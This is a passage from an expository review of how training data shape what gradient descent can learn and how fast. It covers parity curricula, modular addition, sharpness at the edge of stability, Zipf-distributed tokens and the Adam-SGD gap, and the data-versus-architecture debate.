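The order of the examples matters because uniform examples dilute the signal. In the mixture, the average of $x_iy$ differs between relevant and irrelevant coordinates by $\rho\,m^9(1-m^2)$. With $\rho=1\%$ and $m=0.9$, a learner needs about 46 million mixed examples before this difference is five times the sampling error. With sparse examples alone, the same test takes 770, which is the number in a mixed dataset of 77,000.

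The theorem holds for parities of any fixed number $k$ of coordinates. With the curriculum, a two-layer ReLU network learns the parity in about $d$ steps. Without it, if $k\ge6$ and $\rho$ is about $d^{-4}$, a fully connected network of similar size and any depth needs at least about $d^2$ steps. The proof of the first result assumes that the layers are trained one at a time, with a special loss that subtracts the average label, so that the weights on irrelevant coordinates stay near zero.

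The lower bound assumes noisy SGD and batches of at least about $1/\rho^2$ examples. For $d=100$ and $\rho=d^{-4}$, each batch needs at least about $10^{16}$ examples, of which one in 100 million is sparse. The theorem also measures training in steps rather than examples, and the curriculum needs more examples as $\rho$ shrinks because it has to find enough sparse ones.

The experiments are much closer to practice. Abbe and colleagues trained all the layers of a network with four hidden layers together on the product of five out of 100 coordinates, using sparse inputs of mean 0.98. With the curriculum, the number of steps did not depend on $\rho$, the fraction of sparse examples, but with ordinary training it rose as $\rho$ fell. The curriculum saved the most examples at $\rho=0.01$. When half the examples were sparse, it took more steps than ordinary training.

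How much the curriculum helps also depends on the target. It sped up learning of the first product in $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5+\frac12x_6\cdots x_{11}$ but not the second. It hardly helped on $\frac12(x_1x_2+x_1\cdots x_6)$, which already contains an easy term.

### Modular addition with different training data

Parity is addition modulo 2. Adding uniformly random numbers modulo a larger number $q$ is hard for the same reason, which is that no partial sum correlates with the total. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained small transformers to add $N$ numbers modulo $q$ and tested them on uniformly random inputs. The training inputs were also uniform in some runs, while in others many of them had some numbers set to zero, which leaves fewer numbers to add.

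The table shows the percentage of answers within $0.5\%$ of $q$ for $q=257$. The tilted version favours long sums but keeps a substantial share of short ones. For $N=16$, about a third of its examples have eight or fewer non-zero numbers. (The paper's formula, read literally, favours short sums, but its description and the rest of its numbers fit the opposite.)

| Numbers added | Uniform inputs | All lengths equally common | Tilted towards long sums |
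| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| 32 | 1.3 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 95.3 | 98.9 |
| 128 | 1.3 | 92.7 | 96.1 |

Guessing scores about 1%, so the uniformly trained transformers learned nothing, even though their training data had the same distribution as the test data. Memorisation can't explain the successes, because the 10 million distinct training examples are a negligible fraction of the $257^{16}$ possible inputs for $N=16$. Saxena and colleagues also changed the loss function, but for 16 and 32 numbers an ordinary squared error worked about as well, so the gain in those cases comes from the data.

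In a run with $N=64$, the transformer became accurate on sums of a few non-zero numbers before longer ones. Replacing zero with another fixed number gave similar results, presumably because a sum that is mostly constant still has only a few unknown parts. A curriculum that started with short sums matched the fixed mixture at $N=16$, but at $N=128$ it averaged 85%, compared with 96% for the mixture, and varied much more between runs. Abbe and colleagues found that ordering the data clearly helped when easy examples were rare, but in this mixture they are common enough to learn from without ordering.

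The proportions of the different lengths matter too. In an experiment on the parity of 256 bits, another transformer scored 99.4% with the tilted mixture of lengths, but 50.2% when it trained only on full-length inputs or on a mixture with all lengths equally common. On products of 16 numbers, however, the method got 98% of answers within 1% of $q$ for $q=257$ but only 3% for $q=3{,}329$, compared with about 2% from guessing.

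Training can also improve without a change in the input distribution. In *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*, Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026) studied Gaussian inputs and a target that applies the same link function along $r$ directions, each a cyclic shift of one unknown direction. For information exponent $p\ge3$, online SGD needs about $r\,d^{p-1}$ examples to find one of these directions. If each step averages the gradient over all $r$ shifted copies of its example, SGD needs only about $d^{p-1}$, the same as a network with shared weights. For $d=1{,}000$, $r=20$ and $p=3$, that is about one million examples instead of 20 million. Averaging over the copies reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its expected value, but each step takes more computation.

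### Gaussian inputs and a small convolutional network

Isotropic inputs make parities hard, but they make some other problems easy. Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, studied a network that cuts its input into $K$ separate patches $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(K)}$, applies the same weight vector to each and averages the results:

$$f(x;w)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\max\bigl(0,\,w\cdot x^{(i)}\bigr).$$

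A network of the same form produces the labels, so a perfect fit exists. But finding weights that nearly fit the labels is NP-complete for arbitrary inputs, so no known efficient algorithm solves every case.

The proof encodes a puzzle in the training data. For $K=2$, the puzzle is to split a set into two parts so that neither part contains all of any subset on a given list. Each element becomes an input with label $\frac12$, and each listed subset becomes an input with label 0. For the set $\{1,2,3\}$ and the subsets $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, one solution puts 1 and 3 in the first part and 2 in the second. The corresponding weights are $(1,-3,1)$ for the first part and $(-3,1,-3)$ for the second. Element 1 gives the output $\frac12(1+0)=\frac12$, which matches its label. The subset $\{1,2\}$ gives $1-3$ and $-3+1$, both negative, so the ReLUs output zero. Conversely, any weights that nearly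 fit the labels give a valid split, because a subset that lay entirely inside one part would make the output positive.

When the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, the average loss depends only on the length of $w$ and its angle to the true weights $w^\star$. It has a maximum at zero, a single minimum at $w^\star$ and one saddle, in the direction opposite $w^\star$. Every gradient step turns $w$ towards $w^\star$, so a random start almost never leads to the saddle. Gradient descent reaches a loss of order $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. This result applies to the loss averaged over all inputs, not the loss on a finite training set.

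Brutzkus and Globerson compared training on a hard and an easy dataset, each with 800 examples. The hard set encoded a puzzle with 40 elements and 760 subsets. The easy set had Gaussian inputs, labeled by a network whose weights solve the puzzle. AdaGrad, a variant of gradient descent, recovered those weights from the Gaussian data. On the puzzle data, it stalled at a loss of about 0.06, compared with roughly 0.1 for a network whose weights are all zero. These figures appear to be square roots of the mean squared error, which is 0.0125 for the all-zero network. The puzzle inputs are artificial, and nothing suggests that photographs resemble them.

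Gaussian inputs no longer guarantee that gradient descent succeeds if a slight change to the network makes its patches overlap. In one example with two weights, gradient descent gets stuck with probability at least $1/4$. Across more than 1,200 true weight vectors, though, its estimated chance of reaching the global minimum was always at least $1/17$, so 50 random starts should find it at least about 95% of the time.

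### Patterns that occur together with the label

Photographs contain recurring patterns, such as wheels or windows, and *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2022) models inputs of this kind. Each input is a sum of patterns from an unknown list of $D$ patterns, and the label depends on how many patterns from an unknown group of $k$ are present. The classes are equally common, each pattern in the group has the same positive correlation with the label, and the other patterns occur independently.

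Under these assumptions, gradient descent trains a two-layer network of polynomial width to any chosen error. The first step moves the hidden weights towards the sum of the relevant patterns, because the gradient along each relevant pattern is proportional to that pattern's correlation with the label, while the gradient along each background pattern is close to zero. Many small errors remain along background patterns, and the second step reduces them relative to the signal.

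Shi and colleagues then removed the structure by making each pattern present independently with probability $1/2$. The possible labels include parities, so a statistical query method that does even slightly better than guessing needs either at least $\frac12\binom{D}{k}^{1/3}$ queries or a tolerance no larger than the inverse of that number. With $D=1{,}000$ and $k=20$, the number is about $3.5\times10^{13}$.

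The simulation used parity labels with $D=100$ and $k=5$. With the structure, a classifier on the hidden units scored 52% after one gradient step and about 100% after two. Without it, the network did no better than guessing. The theorem alone doesn't explain that failure, because its bound at this size is only about 211.

In this model, the input distribution has to match the target, because the patterns that determine the label must also correlate with that label. With biased coins, by contrast, the same input distribution works for every choice of ten coordinates.

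In a related test on real images, Shi and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10, used it to label an equal mixture of CIFAR-10 images and Gaussian noise, and trained a second network on the labeled mixture. The second network learned the labels of the real images about as well as a network trained directly on CIFAR-10, but learned the labels of the noise more slowly and less accurately. The first network labeled both halves, so the difference comes from the inputs. The difference was smaller on handwritten digits.

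### Inputs with more spread in some directions

In a single-index model, unequal spread can point towards the relevant direction $u$. Braun, Ha and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, took Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix $Q$ and trained a single ReLU unit with ordinary online SGD. In their bounds, the input dimension $d$ gives way to an effective dimension,

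$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}Q}{u^\top Qu},$$

which is the total variance of the inputs divided by their variance along $u$. For isotropic inputs it equals $d$. If the information exponent is 1 or 2, the unit finds a direction with a substantial overlap in about $d_{\text{eff}}$ steps, up to slowly growing factors. For an exponent $k\ge3$, it takes about $d_{\text{eff}}/m_0^{2(k-2)}$ steps, where $m_0$ is the initial correlation between the unit's projection of the input and the target's.

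The table gives three cases with $d=1{,}000$ and exponent 3, ignoring constants.

| Variance of the inputs | Effective dimension | Initial correlation | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in every direction | 1,000 | 0.032 | $10^6$ |
| 1 along $u$, $1/7$ elsewhere | 144 | 0.083 | $2\times10^4$ |
| 1 along a direction perpendicular to $u$, $1/7$ elsewhere | 1,006 | 0.032 | $10^6$ |

The inputs in the last two rows are spread unevenly to the same degree, but only the spread along $u$ helps. Whitening the inputs in the second row would remove the advantage.

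Braun and colleagues compared the first two distributions in a simulation with exponent 2 and found that learning was much faster with the larger variance along $u$. Their theorem requires that the variance along $u$ not be tiny compared with the largest variance, and that the unit start with a positive correlation. According to an earlier analysis, training with the weights fixed to a sphere fails on such inputs unless the method uses the covariance matrix. Ordinary SGD does not need the covariance matrix.

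### Many noisy copies of a few hidden variables

Real measurements are often redundant. For example, many genes may respond to the same few processes in a cell. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, model this with $N$ hidden bits $s_i=\pm1$, each a fair coin flip. The $d$ input coordinates form $N$ clusters, and each coordinate $j$ in cluster $i$ equals $s_i$ times its own independent noise $\xi_j$, which has mean $m_j$. The label can be any function of the hidden bits.

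The signal in cluster $i$ is $v_i=\sum_j m_j^2$, where $j$ runs over the cluster's coordinates. The identifiability assumption requires every cluster to hold at least a fixed share of the total signal $v$, so that every hidden bit stays detectable as $d$ grows. A high signal-to-noise ratio means that $v$ grows in proportion to $d$.

Suppose three hidden bits each have 100 copies, and each copy is wrong with probability 0.2. The noise then has mean $0.6$, so $v_i=36$ and $v=108$. A majority vote within each cluster of copies gets its bit wrong with probability below one in a billion. But the network isn't told which coordinates form each cluster. If the label is the product of the three bits, it is also uncorrelated with every single coordinate and with the product of any two.

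Training still works because a hidden unit adds up its responses to the copies of each bit. With random starting weights of size $1/\sqrt{300}\approx0.058$, its combined response to each bit is typically about $\sqrt{36/300}\approx0.35$. For a parity of three uniform coordinates, the gradient on one weight contains the product of the other two weights, about 0.003. Here the corresponding product is 0.12, and it doesn't shrink when all the clusters grow in proportion to $d$, so training searches among three bits rather than 300 coordinates.

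Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that about $\log^2 d$ examples are enough for a fixed target and accuracy when the first layer takes one large gradient step and the second layer is then trained. The theorem uses polynomial activations, and the width grows like $2^N$, so the number of hidden bits has to stay small. In experiments with ordinary SGD and ReLU units, the number of examples needed for the three-bit parity stayed roughly constant once $d$ was large enough, and it rose as the copies became noisier.

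They also classified about 12,000 blood cells into three types from gene activity. The accuracy curves for 200 or more genes nearly coincided. The estimated signal-to-noise ratio was 0.29, about what copies with a 23% error rate would give. These results fit the model, but the test is mild because the three cell types are well separated in a simple two-dimensional plot of the data.

### Inputs that look the same from every direction

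The length of a Gaussian input can also make learning faster. An isotropic Gaussian vector is a length $r$ times an independent random direction $z$. In *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025) found that discarding $r$ can make learning much slower, even though $r$ carries no information about $u$ and is nearly constant in 1,000 dimensions, at $31.6\pm0.7$.

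For Gaussian inputs and a generative exponent $k>1$, the efficient algorithm of Damian and colleagues takes about $d^{k/2+1}$ operations. Rescaling every input to length 1, a common preprocessing step, leaves the number of examples the same but raises the number of operations to at least about $d^k$ for statistical query methods. With $k=4$ and $d=1{,}000$, that is at least about $10^{12}$ operations instead of about $10^9$.

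To see why, take $k=4$, where the signal is the polynomial $\mathrm{He}_4(u\cdot x)$. With $t=u\cdot z$, this is $r^4t^4-6r^2t^2+3$. Its degree-four part on the sphere is expensive to search, but there is also a degree-two part, which a learner can find from the leading eigenvector of a $d\times d$ matrix. The coefficient of that part is

$$6r^2\left(\frac{r^2}{d+4}-1\right),$$

which is positive for slightly longer inputs and negative for slightly shorter ones. A learner that knows the length can correct the sign. Without the length, the two signs almost cancel. Online SGD gains nothing from the length, so rescaling the inputs leaves its training nearly unchanged.

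Joshi and colleagues extended the analysis to every input distribution that is unchanged by rotation, with labels that may also depend on the input's length. For Gaussian inputs, a single method uses both the fewest examples and the fewest operations, but for other distributions there may be no such method. In one case they constructed, the method that uses the fewest examples takes about $d^5$ examples and $d^{10}$ operations, while a faster method takes $d^6$ examples and $d^8$ operations.

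## How the data set the speed and stability of training

Even when gradient descent is heading towards a good solution, the data affect how large its steps can be and how many it needs. This is clearest in linear regression, because the curvature of the loss depends only on the inputs.

### Two features with different spreads

Suppose the model is $w\cdot x$, the loss is half the mean squared error, and the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Apart from a constant, the loss is $\frac12(w-w^\star)^\top\Sigma\,(w-w^\star)$, where $w^\star$ minimizes the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is therefore $\Sigma$. Each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the error along an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, which shrinks the error only if $\eta<2/\lambda$. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, and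 the smallest one then determines how long training takes.

With two uncorrelated features of variance 1 and 0.01, the step size has to stay below 2:

| Step size | Factor for the strong feature | Factor for the weak feature | Steps until both errors fall to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 459 |
| 1.98 | −0.98 | 0.98 | 231 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 0.979 | Never |

Multiplying the weak feature by 10 gives both features variance 1, and a single step of size 1 then reaches the minimum. Rescaling individual features doesn't help if they are strongly correlated. If two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01, and only whitening makes these equal.

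Inputs with a non-zero mean $\mu$ cause a further problem because the Hessian becomes $\Sigma+\mu\mu^\top$. If 3,072 pixel values average 0.5, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at least 768, so the step size has to stay below 0.0026. For this reason, Yann LeCun and colleagues recommended in *Efficient BackProp* (1998) shifting each input variable to mean zero, giving the variables similar spreads, and removing correlations if possible.

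A weak direction slows training only if the labels depend on it. If both true weights are 1 and training starts from zero, the strong feature accounts for 99% of the loss, and one step of size 1 removes that part. If the weak feature's true weight is 10 instead, half of the loss remains after that step. In very wide networks, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel matrix play the same role as the variances here.

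### Sharpness and the stability threshold

In a deeper network the Hessian also depends on the weights, so it changes during training. Its largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. By the same calculation as before, gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges if the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness while training networks on the full batch. The sharpness usually kept rising until it reached $2/\eta$, a rise they call progressive sharpening. Training didn't diverge at that point. The sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why this can happen. Once the sharpness passes the threshold, the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction,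 and the growing oscillation pushes them towards regions with lower sharpness.

When Cohen and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to make training nearly continuous, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the stability threshold, which is 2 divided by the step size, would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training finished in 329 steps. The threshold at that step size is 12.5, so gradient descent reached a good fit without entering the very sharp regions.

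### Which properties of the data raise the sharpness

Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness rose further when they trained on larger subsets of CIFAR-10. It also rose further in deeper and narrower networks, so the data are only one of the causes.

*Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) trained networks on Gaussian inputs with different label vectors. The sharpness rose little when the labels lay along the top eigenvector of the data, and much more when they lay along a bottom one. It also rose much less on Gaussian data than on CIFAR-10. The proposed explanation is that training converges sooner on easier datasets, which leaves less time for the sharpness to grow.

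Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, combined the inputs and labels into one number. Let $\sigma_i$ be the singular values of the data matrix and $d_i$ the component of the labels along the $i$-th singular direction. The dataset difficulty is

$$Q=\sum_i\frac{d_i^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

which is the squared length of the shortest weight vector with which a linear model fits the labels.

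A network $f(x)=v\,(u\cdot x)$, with a weight vector $u$ and a single output weight $v$, shows why $Q$ affects the sharpness. To fit the labels, the product $vu$ has to have length $\sqrt Q$. If the two layers have equal size, then $v^2=\sqrt Q$. The curvature with respect to $u$ is the curvature of linear regression multiplied by $v^2$, so its largest value is $\sigma_1^2\sqrt Q/N$ for $N$ examples. With $D$ layers, the corresponding prediction is

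$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{N}\,Q^{(D-1)/D}.$$

Suppose the labels in the earlier example, with two features of variance 1 and 0.01, have a mean square of 1. If the labels depend only on the strong feature, $Q=1$, and the two-layer network has a sharpness of 2 at its balanced minimum. If they depend only on the weak feature, $Q=100$ and the sharpness is about 10, so the largest stable step near the minimum is five times smaller. In linear regression, by contrast, the labels do not affect the curvature.

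Yoo and colleagues computed $Q$ for pairs of classes from three datasets:

| Classes | 100 examples | 300 examples | 1,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cats and dogs (CIFAR-10) | 0.22 | 1.7 | 44 |
| The digits 3 and 5 on house numbers (SVHN) | 1.2 | 21 | 859 |
| Spoken "yes" and "no" (Google speech commands) | 0.26 | 1.7 | 26 |

For cats and dogs, the predicted sharpness of a two-layer network rises from 365 at 100 examples to 5,243 at 1,000. Almost all of the increase comes from $Q$, because $\sigma_1^2/N$ stays near 780. The formula also predicts that depth raises the sharpness when $Q$ is above 1 and lowers it when $Q$ is below 1. With five layers, the predicted sharpness is 231 at 100 examples and 16,391 at 1,000.

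Yoo and colleagues then trained wider networks on 50 random subsets of each kind and compared the final sharpness with the prediction. The correlation was 0.99 for a five-layer linear network on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network on house numbers. The prediction ranks the datasets well by sharpness, but its absolute values are off for these networks.

Progressive sharpening doesn't need a rich dataset. According to the dissertation *On the Emergent Structures of Deep Neural Networks*, a two-layer linear network trained on a single example shows the essential behavior. With the loss $\frac12(uv-10)^2$ and both weights starting near zero and equal, the sharpness grows from 10 to 20 by the time the network fits its one label. So the data affect how far the sharpness rises but not whether it can rise. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes sharpening as a property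 of the loss landscape that appears only if the learning rate is small enough.

### Which examples limit the step

A few unusual examples can dominate the sharpest direction. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 10,000 images of cars and trucks and tracked 200 of them in four groups: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, images they had shifted far from their class average, and typical images with the wrong label. When the sharpness reached the threshold, they split the run into two copies. One kept the same step size, and the other used half of it, which took it away from the threshold.

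For the same total of step sizes, the copy at the threshold made more progress on the shifted and mislabeled images, and less on the typical and boundary ones. The advantage for the shifted images largely disappeared when each one was moved the same distance in its own random direction instead of a shared one. So the unusual examples have to share a direction as well as be far from the average. With cross-entropy loss, only the mislabeled images showed the advantage, because the gradients of the others shrank once the network classified them confidently. The effect was weaker on tasks with more classes.

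These results hold most cleanly for full-batch training. With small random batches, the sharpness is lower and doesn't settle at $2/\eta$, so *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) instead measures the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient.

### Rare words

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $k$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. Consider a linear model that predicts the next token from the current one, which is encoded as a vector with a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, point out that the Hessian's eigenvalues for this model are exactly the token frequencies. The most common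 token limits the step size, and the 10,000th most common one has a curvature 10,000 times smaller, so gradient descent learns it much more slowly.

If the step size is the inverse of the top frequency, each step multiplies the error for token $k$ by $1-1/k$. With $d$ tokens, the fraction of the excess loss left after $t$ steps is

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^d\frac1k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{2t}}{\sum_{k=1}^d\frac1k}.$$

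For $d=30{,}000$, gradient descent removes half of the excess loss in about 37 steps, 90% in about 3,500 and 99% in about 22,000. In general, reaching a small relative error $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d^{1-\varepsilon}$ steps.

Rare tokens matter here because there are so many of them that, under Zipf's law, tokens outside the top 100 make up about half of the text. If frequencies fell as $1/k^2$ instead, a few tokens would account for nearly all of the loss, and the number of training steps wouldn't grow with the vocabulary.

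Adam divides each entry of its update by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. Theorists often study sign descent in place of Adam. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by the same amount. Kunstner and Bach show that, with a step size tuned to the length of the run, sign descent needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ steps under Zipf's law. For $d=30{,}000$, their formula gives roughly 200 steps to remove 90% of the excess loss. Their predictions for both sign descent and gradient descent were close to the results on real web text. Under the $1/k^2$ law, gradient descent is faster, because sign descent still needs about $\sqrt d$ steps and gradient descent needs fewer.

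### Creating the imbalance in other data

Text differs from photographs in many ways, so uneven word frequencies might not be the reason gradient descent does worse than Adam on language models. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, tested this by creating a similar imbalance in image data. On the MNIST handwritten digits, gradient descent and Adam both drive the training loss to zero. They added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, made by copying digits and drawing a barcode in the corner. These rare classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam made progress on both halves.

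They found the same gap with a convolutional network on ImageNet photographs when they sampled the $k$-th class with frequency proportional to $1/k$, but not on a balanced sample of similar size. The gap also appeared in a linear model whose inputs were random numbers unrelated to the labels. Many of these runs used the full batch, so noise from small batches can't be the explanation. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD, which also supports the hypothesis.

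If all the inputs are nearly orthogonal, gradient descent learns each example separately and fits rare classes as fast as common ones, so class imbalance alone isn't enough to slow it on rare classes. Kunstner and colleagues also say that imbalance may not be the only reason for Adam's advantage over gradient descent.

Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, simplified a small transformer in stages. They froze everything except the output layer, removed attention, and finally gave every token the same input vector, so that the model could learn only the overall token frequencies. The gap between SGD and its sign-based version remained at every stage. In the final model, the gradient for each token's score is the predicted probability minus the true one. With 30,000 tokens and a uniform start, a step of size 1 moves the score of the rarest token by only about 0.00003. They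 prove that the number of steps gradient descent needs with a fixed step size grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size $d$, while their bound for sign descent grows only like $(\log d)^2$.

### Later tests and disagreements

Batch size complicates this account. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that batches of 64 and 1,024 sequences had a similar imbalance of tokens, but SGD had trouble only with the larger batches. With those, it did worse than Adam on both common and rare tokens.

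Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* that Adam can outperform SGD on balanced data, and that the gap can nearly vanish on imbalanced data. When they trained a transformer on the human genome, with a vocabulary of five nearly equally common symbols, SGD still ended with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's. On the imbalanced ImageNet task where Kunstner and colleagues had found a clear gap, using a modernised vision transformer with gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each gradient) cut the gap by about 93%. In most of their settings, SGD did better at small batch sizes and Adam at large ones, and the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on both the data and the network.

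These results show that imbalance isn't the only cause of Adam's advantage, but it can still be one, because changing only the class frequencies opened a gap between Adam and SGD in controlled experiments. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) found a way imbalance can contribute in a large model. The output-layer gradients for common tokens are much larger than those for rare ones, which makes SGD unstable at the large step sizes that language models need. In a language model with 7 billion weights, capping the size of each layer's update and of the update for each output token let them raise SGD's learning rate from 0.25 to 300. Its validation loss fell from 3.48 to 2.26, which cut the gap to Adam's 2.21 from 57% to 2.3%. In a smaller model, neither cap was enough on its own.

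### Slow training and missing signal

Bad conditioning is a different obstacle from the one that makes parity hard to learn. In the regression problem with variances 1 and 0.01, the gradient for the weak weight is small but points the right way. If the labels contain no noise, every example gives this gradient the correct sign once the strong weight is correct. Multiplying the gradient by 100 or rescaling the feature therefore fixes the problem.

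The covariance matrix of uniform $\pm1$ inputs is the identity, so parity on these inputs has no conditioning problem of this kind. The difficulty is that sampling noise hides the signal, which is the part of the gradient that depends on the unknown subset. Adam multiplies the noise and the signal by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

A better optimizer can't replace missing examples. If the token frequencies in a 30,000-token vocabulary follow Zipf's law, the rarest token appears about once in 330,000 tokens of text, and rescaling the gradient doesn't make it appear more often.

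Some targets, such as $z^3-3z$ on Gaussian inputs, fall between these two cases, because reusing a batch exposes a signal that is barely detectable in one pass of SGD. Changing the training method can therefore help with more than conditioning.

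## Whether the credit belongs to the data or the architecture

When gradient descent succeeds, the data, the network and the training method all contribute, and researchers disagree about which matters most. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, randomising the labels lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on new images by 76 points and a fully connected network's by 42. Replacing the convolutional network with the fully connected one lowered accuracy by 33 points with correct labels and made no difference with random ones. The effect of each factor depends on the other, so nobody can simply divide the credit between them. The effects also depend on how much each factor is changed, and random labels are a drastic change.

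### What photographs have in common

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Robert Batterman and James Woodward credit the data. They argue that photographs share specific statistical features, that networks use these features, and that nobody can explain the networks' success by studying the networks alone.

Their evidence starts with photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey park in the 1990s. The two measured how strongly the brightness varied at each spatial frequency $k$, which is high for fine detail and low for broad shapes. The power fell as $1/k^{2-\eta}$ with $\eta=0.19$, so doubling the frequency cuts the power by a factor of about 3.5. Turning every pixel pure black or white changed $\eta$ only to 0.20. Averaging the pixels over blocks of up to $32\times32$ left the shape of the contrast distribution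 unchanged, so the pictures look statistically the same across those scales.

Ruderman explained the power law with a model in which cut-outs representing objects, each painted a random uniform grey, fall onto a plane, and later ones partly cover earlier ones. Two points in the resulting picture are correlated only if they lie on the same cut-out. If the apparent sizes of the objects follow a power law, so do the correlations. The model also reproduces the small changes in brightness within an object and the jumps at its edge, which Batterman and Woodward stress.

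The datasets that researchers train on follow a similar law. Noam Levi and Yaron Oz computed the eigenvalues of the pixel covariance matrix for several image collections. Beyond the largest few, the $i$-th largest eigenvalue fell as $i^{-1-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ at most $1/2$ in every collection. If this law held with $\alpha=1/2$ for all 3,072 directions of a small colour image, the weakest direction would have about 170,000 times less variance than the strongest. This spread slows gradient descent but does little harm if the labels depend mostly on the strong directions, as Arora and colleagues found for the tangent kernel matrix.

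Batterman and Woodward also treat the power law as a sign that recognising objects requires correlations among three or more pixels. That doesn't follow, because Levi and Oz generated Gaussian data with the same power law, and means and pairwise correlations determine a Gaussian distribution completely. The contrast distribution is better evidence, because it has fatter tails than any Gaussian.

Batterman and Woodward also report a direct test on MNIST. It converted the handwritten digits to black and white and calculated how often two pixels a given distance apart are both white, averaged over all positions. The resulting plots looked much alike for different digits. Adding a third pixel at a fixed offset made sevens and fours easier to tell apart. But the plots were compared only by eye, and averaging over positions discards useful information. A linear classifier, which weights each pixel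 by its position, gets about nine in ten of these digits right.

Higher-order correlations can also be very hard to find. If two classes differ only in the product of three unknown pixels, the label is a parity, and an image of 784 pixels contains about 80 million triples to search. So training needs natural images to have both informative higher-order correlations and simpler patterns that lead gradient descent to them.

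### Can one restate facts about the data as facts about the network?

One objection to crediting the data is that any helpful fact about the data is really a limit on the network. If training tends to find functions with small weights, and such functions suit photographs, then this tendency effectively shrinks the set of functions that training can reach, and that smaller set explains the success.

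Batterman and Woodward agree that one can sometimes redescribe things this way, but they deny that doing so removes the data from the explanation. The same network, with the same preference for small weights, can fit both real and random labels. The function that fits random labels presumably needs much larger weights, and it fails on new examples. Because the preference is the same in both cases, the data must account for the difference.

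Few photographs are ambiguous between a cat and a dog, so few examples lie near the boundary between the classes. The share of examples near the boundary is a fact about the data, and one can't plausibly redescribe it as a limit on the network, because it can change while the set of functions that the network can compute stays the same.

The reply shows that the data are part of the explanation, but not that they matter more than the network, because one could hold the photographs fixed and vary the network's preference instead. Batterman and Woodward's own example of failure, tabular data, shows that the data and the network have to suit each other. Tables have no neighbouring pixels or smooth regions, and methods based on decision trees usually do better on them than neural networks do. The tables are learnable, but they suit the networks' preferences less well.

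### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

The best-known argument for the importance of the learner is David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a one-line proof of a version for finite sets. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible labels, so there are $k^n$ ways to label all the inputs. A learner sees the labels of $m$ inputs. If all $k^n$ labelings are equally likely beforehand, then the $k^{n-m}$ labelings that agree with the examples are equally likely afterwards, and each label occurs on each unseen input in exactly $1/k$ of them. Every learner therefore has an average accuracy of $1/k$ on unseen inputs, which is 50% for two labels.

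Suppose a learner knows the labels of 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs. Then $2^{64}$, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$, functions still fit those labels. Only 83 million of them agree with the true function on at least 58 of the other 64 inputs, so a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit has about a one in 200 billion chance of choosing one of these.

The no free lunch theorem depends on averaging uniformly over all labelings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that almost all of these labelings have no pattern. The Kolmogorov complexity of a list of labels is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and at most a fraction $2^{1-b}$ of all lists can be shortened by $b$ bits or more. The theorem therefore averages over labelings that are almost all unlearnable.

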